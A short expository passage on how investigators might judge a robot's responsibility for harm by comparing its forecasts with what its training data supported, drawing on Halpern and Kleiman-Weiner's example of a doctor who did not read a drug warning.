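A review can also consider what the robot should have forecast. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe but hasn't read the warning supplied with it. They would judge the doctor by the probability of harm that someone who had read the warning would have assigned. Investigators could similarly compare the robot's forecast with what its training data supported. If the robot forecast no crossings despite hundreds in the data, the learning method failed, but if the data contained none, the developers sent the robot into a garden it had not trained for.
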